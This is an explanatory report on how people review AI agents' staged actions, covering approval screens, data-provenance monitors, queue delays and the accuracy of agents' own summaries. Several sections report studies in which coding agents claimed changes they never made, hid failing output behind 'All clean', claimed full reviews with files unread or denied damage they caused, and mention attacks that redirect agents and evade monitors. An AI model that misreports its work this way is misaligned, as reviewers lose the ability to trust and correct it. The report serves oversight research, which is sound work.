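Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of the signers of the company's multi-signature wallet, according to *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, describes Zhou logging on one night to approve what appeared to be a routine transfer. Thirty minutes later, Bybit's chief financial officer called to say that hackers had got in.

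MSMT, a team through which 11 countries monitor sanctions against North Korea, reported in October 2025 that the signers had approved a request giving the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' screens had shown a routine internal transfer because the attackers had altered the wallet software's display.

Binding would not have prevented this, because the network executed exactly the transaction that the signers signed. Requiring several signatures also helped less than it should have, because signers who rely on the same false display are likely to make the same mistake. A second approver adds much more protection if they check the transaction on a separate system.

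Bybit's signers could also have checked the transaction on the separate hardware device used for signing, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they didn't verify the full details there. Such devices often show technical data that few people can interpret, so even a conscientious signer who checked might not have understood it.

Similar thefts have happened without a false display. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, another cryptocurrency exchange, after two people unwittingly signed transactions that transferred control of it. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the attackers had spent months winning the staff's trust in person. The firm advises companies to give approvers complete and independently verified information, and to wait one to three days between approving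 a major transaction and executing it.

### Making the screen match the action

The most direct defense is to build the approval screen from the exact action that will run, using software the agent can't alter. For an email, the screen should show every recipient, including blind copies, and the real destination of each link. For a pull request, it should show every package the change adds or updates, including dependencies of other packages. When Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers, all of them approved an email based on the agent's incomplete description but refused it when they saw the real recipients.

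The exact action also has to be readable. In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, launched a standard meant to end blind signing, where people approve transactions they can't read. Under the standard, as Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing*, contributors write plain descriptions of what transactions do, in a shared format, and a public registry stores them. Independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy, and each wallet's developers decide which sources to trust. The wallet can then show the signer a plain description next to the transaction.

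A clear description of a transaction would help a signer who sees the real transaction but can't read it. It wouldn't help much if an attacker controlled the screen, as at Bybit, because the attacker could replace the description too. A firm would still want to check large transfers on a second device, and clear descriptions would make that check more useful. The signer also has to trust the people who wrote and reviewed the description.

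Text can contain invisible characters, or characters that change the order in which others appear. The review screen can mark each one. Deleting them all would damage legitimate text, because some languages and many emoji depend on them. Code rarely needs them outside text meant for users, so a reviewer could reasonably reject a code change that contains them until someone explains why they are there.

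An email can also load images and other material from an outside server when someone opens it. The server's owner may then learn that someone is reading the draft, and could show the reviewer one image and the recipient another. A review screen should block remote content and mark what it blocked. If the reviewer needs to see an image, the agent's software can store a copy in the draft so the recipient gets the same one. Links are harder to control, because a linked page can change after approval without its address changing.

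### The Consent Ledger study

None of these measures reveals a cumulative violation, because the exact action can look harmless. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that adds the relevant history. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, followed by the agent's earlier steps, the exact action awaiting approval, and a short statement connecting them. In the auditor example, the owner would read that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice lines and that the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the record of each step behind the statement.

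The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the user's rule, so the reviewer has to decide that by comparing the statement with the original instruction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to test the ledger against three simpler screens, with 20 people using each of the four. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six violations, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

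| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact details, the original instruction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
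| Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the ledger approved less than half as many violations as people with the plain prompt. Most of that 30.8-percentage-point drop came from having more information, because the log alone accounts for 22.5 points. The pattern was similar for questions about what the action would do, which people answered correctly 57.1% of the time with the plain prompt, 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the ledger.

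Whether organizing the facts helped is much less certain. The ledger's users approved 29 of 120 violations, and the log's users approved 39. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as task type and length, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favor. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the ledger may be no better than the log. The ledger's users decided about five seconds faster, but the interval for that difference ran from 11 seconds to almost zero.

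The ledger didn't help with the most intricate cases, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved seven of 30 of these with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

The results also warrant caution because the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and the paper doesn't state whether they assigned people to the screens at random. The study used only correct ledger statements. A reviewer might trust an incorrect one and approve something that the full log would have made them question. The researchers recommend testing this next.

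### The trade-off when bad items are rare

Half of the proposed actions in the study were violations. In a real queue the share should be far smaller, which changes the balance between violations caught and legitimate work lost. Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and its reviewers perform exactly as the volunteers did. Replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would have these effects:

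- **Bad approvals:** 10 × (0.550 − 0.242) ≈ 3 fewer
- **Wrongful rejections:** 990 × (0.917 − 0.858) ≈ 58 more
- **Review time:** 1,000 × (33.2 − 16.3) seconds ≈ 4.7 hours more

The firm would wrongly reject about 19 legitimate items and spend an extra hour and a half on review for each bad approval it prevents. That could be worthwhile for large supplier payments, where a mistake may be permanent, but usually not for routine replies to customers.

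If half of the 1,000 items were bad, as in the study, the ledger would prevent 154 bad approvals and add only 29 wrongful rejections at the same rates. The study's accuracy scores, 80.8% for the ledger and 68.3% for the plain prompt, reflect that even split. With ten bad items in 1,000, the plain prompt would produce more correct decisions overall because its users approve more of everything. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between screens when a bad approval does far more harm than a wrongful rejection.

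Compared with the log, the ledger would prevent less than one more bad approval per 1,000 items. It would add about 17 wrongful rejections and save an hour and a half. All these small differences are uncertain.

The calculation also treats the median time as the average, and real reviewers wouldn't behave just like the volunteers. A reviewer who sees a violation in one item out of a hundred will probably approve more readily than one who finds them in every second item and has good reason to be suspicious. That would mean fewer wrongful rejections but more bad approvals. The ledger's benefit could be smaller or larger under those conditions, and the study doesn't show which.

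### Tracing where data came from

To describe the auditor's attachment correctly, software has to determine that the file contains raw invoice lines. It can't rely on the agent's account, because the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects.

The monitor keeps a list of origins for each file. If the agent creates a file *f* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

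L(*f*) ⊇ L(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious. The monitor keeps the origins of all the inputs, even though the agent may have used only one of them, so that sensitive data stays traceable. Before an outgoing action, it compares those origins with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Without the links between files, detection of cumulative violations fell to 60.0%. Removing the comparison with the user's instruction reduced it to 37.5% and increased false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for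 the user's own rule.

The monitor can also block actions by itself. In a test of two agents on tasks that contained attacks, it stopped any action it classified as a violation or unknown. The share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

These are large reductions for a small loss of legitimate work, and they required no human attention. But the tests used only 24 attack templates, repeated with variations, and both agents ran on small language models well behind the best models of late 2026. Detection of cumulative violations fell to 75.0% against attacks designed to adapt to the monitor, and to 63.8% when parts of the record were missing. With an incomplete record, blocking every unknown action also reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A firm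 whose agent uses many outside services would often have gaps in its record.

Other researchers use the same principle to enforce rules automatically. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) attaches labels to the data that tools read and carries them over to the agent's later messages and actions. A tool call runs only if its labels satisfy the firm's policy. The labels have to be conservative here too, because nobody can tell precisely which parts of its input a language model used. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a related system, CaMeL, which limits how outside data can influence what the agent does. That also protects against the fake bank details in a supplier's message, where the danger is untrusted data coming in rather than confidential data going out.

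Tracing where a draft's information came from can reveal a leak that a search of the outgoing text would miss. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps a list of who may receive each sensitive record. Before a message goes out, a checker compares it with the records that may have contributed to it, and can detect confidential information even if the agent has paraphrased it or left parts out. A human reviewer could benefit from the same comparison, because a paraphrase is easier to recognize next to the original.

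Cautious labels can also block work that the user wants. The summary totals for the auditor come from the same invoices as the forbidden lines, so a system that only passed labels along would block both. Someone has to specify that adding up the invoices makes the result safe to send. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, identifies a need for principled rules about when to relax such labels. It also criticizes existing methods because they slow agents down, but a short delay hardly matters for a draft that will wait hours for its reviewer.

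Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. If the monitor had no record of how the agent produced report.csv, the owner would know to open the file before sending it.

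## Can reviewers rely on the agent's own summary?

One of the four pull requests in the owner's morning queue changes 600 lines in 14 files. The agent has put a three-sentence summary of its work above the code. The owner will probably read the summary first and use it to decide which files to open, if any.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them. Some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, and some relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One complained about how much code agents produce.

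An agent's summary can mislead a reviewer. The agent may claim work it didn't do, such as a test it never ran. It may leave out work it did, such as a change to the login page that it made while fixing an invoice. It may also describe its work too vaguely for the reviewer to check, as in "improved error handling".

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. All came from fairly popular public projects on GitHub. The researchers gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

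s = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*_f + 0.3*s*ₜ

The first part, *s*ₛ, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second, *s*_f, measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions changed, so a description that mentions new tests scores badly if no test file changed. The third, *s*ₜ, measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The second part counts most because it is the easiest to verify.

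Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand, and the team chose 0.61 as the cut-off because it best reproduced their judgments. In the full set, 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which the study counts as a strong mismatch.

| Agent | Pull requests | Strongly mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
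| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The 1.7% is the share that the score flagged, and the true share of misleading descriptions could be much higher. On the 600 hand-checked pull requests, the score's precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clear mismatches. These rates are consistent with a sample containing 42 clear mismatches, of which the score flagged 23.

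If the score performed as well on the full set as on the sample, the true mismatch rate would be about 2.4%. If pull requests with passing scores contained mismatches as often as they did in the sample (19 in 569), the rate would be about 4.6%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the researchers deliberately spread the sample across the range of scores. Both also exclude descriptions that only partly matched the code.

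The team classified the problems in 432 pull requests that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched, a group that overlaps with the 406 flagged ones but isn't identical. In 45.4% of the 432, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0% it understated the scope of the changes, and in 18.8% it was boilerplate or unfinished text. False claims made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, while understated scope was the most common problem for Cursor and Devin. Understated scope seems more dangerous because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will find it missing, but has no reason to look for one the description leaves out.

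Developers accepted 28.3% of the strongly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, a gap of 51.7 percentage points. Copilot accounts for much of that gap. Without its pull requests, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% and 82%, a gap of only 20 points, so the overall figures may overstate how often reviewers notice a bad description.

Some of Copilot's mismatches were probably jobs it started but never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A developer can reject such a pull request without reading it carefully. Mismatched pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both associations remained after the team adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but a difficult task could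 still cause both a poor description and a slow or unsuccessful review.

### Similar wording can hide an omission

A second study, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), looks more reassuring. It compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, measuring how many words each description shared with its code changes. It also used language models to convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the lists. On one such measure, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 out of 1 and people's averaged 0.93. Word overlap was also slightly higher for agents, at 0.12 against 0.10.

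Agents' descriptions therefore seem about as closely related to the code as people's are. But a description can be similar to a change without covering all of it. Suppose the agent rewrites the invoice page and also removes a permission check from one line. A description that mentions only the invoice page would still score well, because nearly all the changed code concerns invoices. "Adds a permission check" and "removes a permission check" would also get similar scores, despite having opposite meanings.

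Measures of this kind are also poor at finding mismatches. When Gong and colleagues tried one, it flagged 60.0% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of the flags in the hand-checked sample were correct. Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at merged pull requests, which leaves out those that reviewers rejected. In Gong and colleagues' data, 291 of the 406 strongly mismatched pull requests were never merged.

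### Newer measurements

The agents in both studies date from 2025. More recent studies have checked individual claims in agents' reports, and they found many more faults.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. This is much higher than 1.7% partly because one bad claim was enough to count a long report as unfaithful, and because people read every report. The reports were also messages to a user during a session, not pull request descriptions. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to share their logs, so the figure describes this sample and not coding agents in general.

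Many of the faulty reports that Yang and colleagues describe were about work the agent had really done. One agent combined two versions of the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another agent ran a linter, kept only the line of output showing that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". That didn't establish whether the linter had found errors. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

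Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) identified in 20,574 sessions. The study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, so it missed false claims that the developer believed.

Agents also overstate how thorough their reviews are. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, file-review tasks such as a security audit. The files were always short enough for the model to handle all at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Among those incomplete runs, this share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

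Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents covered more files, but those whose reviews were still incomplete were no more honest about it.

Smyth and colleagues designed their five tasks to be long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. The rates would probably be lower for a short bug fix. The study is still strong evidence that an agent's claim to have reviewed all the files isn't enough reason to skip a review, especially when the job was long and tedious.

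*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 739 trials in which an agent had damaged a database. The agent wrote a report in 616 of them, and it missed or denied the damage in at least 26 of those reports (4.2%). More often, the agent wrote no report, usually because it had reached its step limit, but a user who receives no report at least has a reason to check the database. Altogether, 20.2% of the damaging trials ended without a usable account.

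### Plans and step-by-step displays

A reviewer might look at the agent's initial plan instead of its final summary. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, five of whom treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. One looked at the plan and the result and paid little attention to anything in between.

But agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed sessions from the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. In sessions where the agent stated a plan, it skipped 27.7% of the steps on average. When it followed the plan, its final report usually matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. A reviewer may therefore find that the report matches the plan even though the agent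 did something else.

The final reports also left out most of what the agents did. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the claims referred to about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are harmless, since reviewers don't need to read about every file the agent opened. But a reviewer who has only the report can't tell whether the omitted actions were harmless.

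Showing people all the steps doesn't solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants found the agent's step-by-step account long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

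The second study tried three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

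In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full account and compared this display with the original one. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When they recognized a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one, although the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one.

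The published averages imply that even that small improvement came entirely from two fewer wrongful rejections, and that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But the people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study is too small to settle how large these effects are. A plausible explanation for the false confidence is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark.

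### Three sources for a summary

A better layout can't correct a false summary, so the source of the information matters. The agent that did the work can write the summary, a second model can write or check it, or software can build it from a record of the actual effects.

| Source | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The acting agent | Explaining what it was trying to do and why | Steps it skipped, changes it doesn't mention, results it never checked |
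| A second model | Comparing many claims with the records quickly | Anything the records don't contain, and some errors that they do |
| A record of actual effects | Showing exactly what changed | The reasons for a change, whether it meets the request, and effects in systems that the record doesn't cover |

How well a second model checks a report depends heavily on its setup. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small Claude model to judge whether session logs supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. In one case, an agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

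Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, a checker they built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It goes through a report claim by claim, looks for the kinds of error they had found earlier, and cites evidence for each verdict. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the team simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team designed the checker and labeled the claims, so the checker may do less well elsewhere. Still, a firm that wants a model to check an agent's report should ask for more than a general review.

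A second model also can't confirm what nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues tried to classify 395 disputed claims but couldn't settle 56 of them because the records were insufficient. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems if both rely on the same incomplete log. That caution applies to one developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, who gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed.

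A log of the agent's actions is harder to fake than a summary, because the runtime writes it. But it shows only that the agent issued a command, which may not have achieved its purpose. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, which a log of actions often can't confirm. Some products also mix the agent's own descriptions into what they call a log. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

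The reviewer should therefore look at the current state of whatever the agent changed, such as the pending payment at the bank. For a pull request, this means the changed lines and the test results for that exact version, because a genuine result can come from a different version. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

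A record of effects can't show what led to a change, such as where a new account number came from. For that, the reviewer needs the earlier steps. Seeing those steps also helped people refuse more violations in the Consent Ledger study. *LEDGER* (2026), an unrelated system, lets a reviewer follow links from a claim in the agent's report to the recorded actions behind it. Its designers describe these links as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth, and keep the original records visible so that the reviewer can check the links too.

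These sources work best together. Software can list the effects, the agent can explain them, and a second model can point out where the explanation and the record disagree. Yang and colleagues also recommend that agents state which version each claim concerns, how they checked it and what they haven't checked. For example, an agent that has tested a plugin only against a simulated service would report that and add that nobody has yet tried the plugin with the real one. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

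## How long do staged actions wait, and what does waiting cost?

Even an accurate summary does nothing for a customer until someone reads it and sends the draft. Suppose the agent stages a reply at 2:00 a.m. The owner opens the queue at 8:00, deals with other items first, gets to the reply at 8:40 and sends it a minute later. The approval latency is six hours and 41 minutes, in three parts:

- **Time unseen** (six hours): nobody has opened the queue.
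- **Time queued** (40 minutes): the owner is working on other items.
- **Time under review** (one minute): the owner is reading the reply.

A notification could shorten the time unseen, although few owners would want one at 2 a.m. Halving the review time for every item would also halve the time queued, to 20 minutes, but making only this reply quicker to read would barely help.

### How a queue builds up

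Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of items in a queue to the time they spend there:

L = λW

Here λ is the average number of items arriving per hour, W is the average number of hours each spends waiting and under review, and L is the average number present at any time. If agents stage five items an hour around the clock and each takes six hours to clear on average, about 30 are pending at any time. The law holds for almost any queue that doesn't keep growing, so a firm can estimate its average wait by counting arrivals and pending items.

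Predicting the wait from the reviewer's speed takes a more specific model. In the simplest one, a single reviewer clears an average of μ items an hour, and

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table shows the results for a reviewer who clears 60 items an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per item | Average number of items present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
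| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |

Increasing arrivals from 48 to 57 an hour, or 19%, quadruples the wait. This is because items arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with three free minutes an hour takes much longer to catch up after a burst than one with twelve. At 60 arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

More careful reviewing has a similar effect. If the reviewer spends 72 seconds on each item instead of 60, they can clear only 50 an hour. At 48 arrivals an hour, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review then rises from five minutes to 30. A screen that shows more evidence can add far more waiting time than reading time, but only if the reviewer is already busy.

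The model's results are long-run averages. It assumes that items arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the reviewer is always present and takes items in order. But agents often stage items in bursts. For example, the Gmail-drafting workflow that Tang and colleagues describe checks for new messages only every 15 minutes.

An overnight backlog breaks the assumptions more seriously, because items arrive for hours while nobody reviews them. An owner who starts the day with 40 items and reviews 60 an hour will clear them in 40 minutes if no more arrive. If 48 more arrive every hour, the queue shrinks by only 12 an hour and takes an average of three hours and 20 minutes to empty. If 57 arrive every hour, the average rises to more than 13 hours, so the owner would probably go home with items still pending.

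### Measured waits for agents' pull requests

GitHub records when each pull request opens and closes, so code is the best source of data on waiting. But these records rarely separate the three parts of the latency, and an agent may open a pull request before it has finished the work.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

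The mean wait is much longer, about 16 hours for the merged pull requests that Gong and colleagues drew from the same collection. A minority of very long waits can raise the mean this far while the typical pull request waits only minutes. Among pull requests with adequate descriptions, the mean ranged from 5.7 hours for OpenAI's Codex to 70.2 hours for GitHub Copilot.

Who merges the code probably explains part of that gap. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who runs it, while Copilot uses a bot account. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that developers had merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged Codex cases. Where the records identified who merged Copilot's work, it was always someone else. Developers who merge their own agent's work don't have to wait for a colleague to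 notice it. Of the 306 such merges across all agents, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. The developer may have checked the code while the agent was working, or not at all.

In Qi and colleagues' data, rejections took longer than merges, with a median of 24.3 hours compared with 1.2 hours. About half of the merges happened within an hour, compared with 22% of the rejections, and 26% of the rejections took more than a week. These figures exclude 157 fixes that were still open, so they probably understate how long a typical fix waits.

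More recent data suggest that waits are growing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For people's pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight. Over the same period, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%. Much of the added wait may therefore be time spent on human review or waiting for it to start. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' merge times were largely stable from quarter to quarter. It also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but the difference was negligible.

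These averages don't predict a particular firm's waits well. Russo estimates that, after accounting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity, about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open comes from differences between projects. For waits of several hours, a project one standard deviation slower than average takes about 2.8 times as long.

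*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup with three engineers and many coding agents. When the firm began to enforce approval by someone other than the author of a code change, the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the whole increase in waiting time to the rule, because merges also rose from about 45 to 129 a week and the firm changed its tests and merging procedure in the same period.

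By Little's law, if the average wait had equaled the median, about 17 of the pull requests that eventually merged would have been open at any time under the new rule, compared with fewer than one before. The average wait was probably longer than the median, so the true number was probably higher.

### Whether the agent continues without approval

While a draft waits, the agent can do unrelated work at little risk. For example, if the owner rejects one of five supplier payments, the other four are unaffected. Work that builds on the draft is riskier.

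Suppose the agent designs a new database table, writes code to fill it, adds a web page that displays the data, builds a monthly report from the page and sets up an email that sends the report. Each of the five pull requests depends on the one before. If the reviewer approves each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all five stand is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In the other 41% of cases, a rejection makes the later steps useless or forces the agent to redo them. On average, 3.7 of the five steps remain usable.

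Continuing without waiting for review can still be sensible. If the owner reviews once each morning and the agent stops after every step, the project takes at least five mornings, but it may take only one if the agent continues. A rejection then wastes mainly computing time, as long as the owner reviews the steps in order and stops at the first one rejected. An owner who starts with the monthly report may spend half an hour reviewing it even though a flaw in the table has already ruined it.

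The calculation depends heavily on the approval rate. Project maintainers merged 57% of the closed fixes that Qi and colleagues studied. At that rate, five dependent steps would all be approved only 6% of the time. But real approvals are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who accepts the table's design will probably accept code that uses it correctly, so long chains are more likely to be approved in full than the formula suggests.

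Dependent work can also need a second review even when nobody rejects anything. At Manji's firm, agents built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, and an engineer approved all eight. An agent then combined the upper seven into the bottom one. This changed its content, so GitHub voided its approval, and the engineer had to approve the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files.

Other people's work can also void an approval while a pull request waits. In the weeks when the firm enforced its rule, later changes voided 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 of those cases, the later change only brought in updates from the main version of the code. One engineer described re-approving after such an update as "close to zero effort" when the proposed change itself was the same. But each re-approval lengthens the queue, which leaves more time for the code to change again.

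### Saving a paused task and resuming it

When an agent waits overnight for approval, its runtime has to save the conversation, the results so far, the exact action awaiting approval and the point the task had reached. Otherwise, a restart or crash would lose the work. When the owner decides, the runtime loads all this and continues from there.

Deng and colleagues tested the documented approval features of several frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. The frameworks pause at different places. Agno waits for confirmation of an individual tool call, CrewAI attaches the person's feedback to a step in a larger workflow, and Mastra suspends the task in the middle of a step.

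CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it had saved the approvals correctly. The failures occurred where a workflow split into parallel branches or chose between routes. CrewAI kept the data but not a record that the approved step still had to run. When the researchers fixed this, all 672 actions ran. The runs repeated 42 proposed actions under different conditions, so ordinary users should not expect half of their approved actions to fail.

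Google's Agent Development Kit sometimes failed to carry out actions the user had approved. In three tasks, an agent asked the user to approve two order cancellations at once. When both approvals arrived in one reply, only one cancellation went ahead. This happened with all three language models tested. Both cancellations went ahead when the approvals arrived separately. LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK lost no approved actions in a smaller set of comparable runs.

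CrewAI never carried out a rejected action in these tests, so its fault was safe in that sense, but it could still cause harm. An owner who has approved a supplier payment has little reason to look at it again, and may not learn that it never went out until the supplier complains. The software should therefore list approved actions that haven't run yet and alert the owner if one waits too long.

### The order of review

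Most queues show the oldest or the newest item first, but reviewing short items first reduces the average wait. If a reply takes one minute to review and a pull request takes ten, a reviewer who starts with the pull request finishes the two after 10 and 11 minutes, an average of 10.5. Starting with the reply changes the times to 1 and 11 minutes, an average of 6.

But if short items keep arriving, a large pull request could wait indefinitely. The average also counts every minute of delay equally, which is wrong for a payment due at noon or a purchase at a price that expires today. It seems best to put items with real deadlines first, then short ones, and to move any item up the list after it has waited, say, a day.

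### Expiry and silence

If the owner never responds, the software can leave the action pending, cancel it, carry it out or ask someone else. An ordinary drafts folder leaves it pending, and a delayed send carries it out.

The coding agent Devin closes its own pull request after more than seven days of inactivity. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes closed this way, more than a third of Devin's 101 rejected fixes. In 26 of the 37, no person had written anything. The median time from opening to closing was 209.8 hours, or almost nine days. These closures count as rejections in the data, even though there may have been no decision.

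This default keeps abandoned work from accumulating and limits how out of date a draft can get, but it also discards good work. About 6% of the merged fixes in the study took more than a week to merge, so a strict seven-day limit would have closed them first. A developer can reopen a pull request fairly easily, but an expired payment may lead to a late fee.

Treating silence as consent avoids these losses but removes the protection of staging. Asking a second person is safer if the firm has one with the authority and knowledge to decide. Whatever the default, the draft should show when it expires and what happens then, because an owner who expects a payment to wait may not realize it will lapse.

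### Sending less to the reviewer when the queue is long

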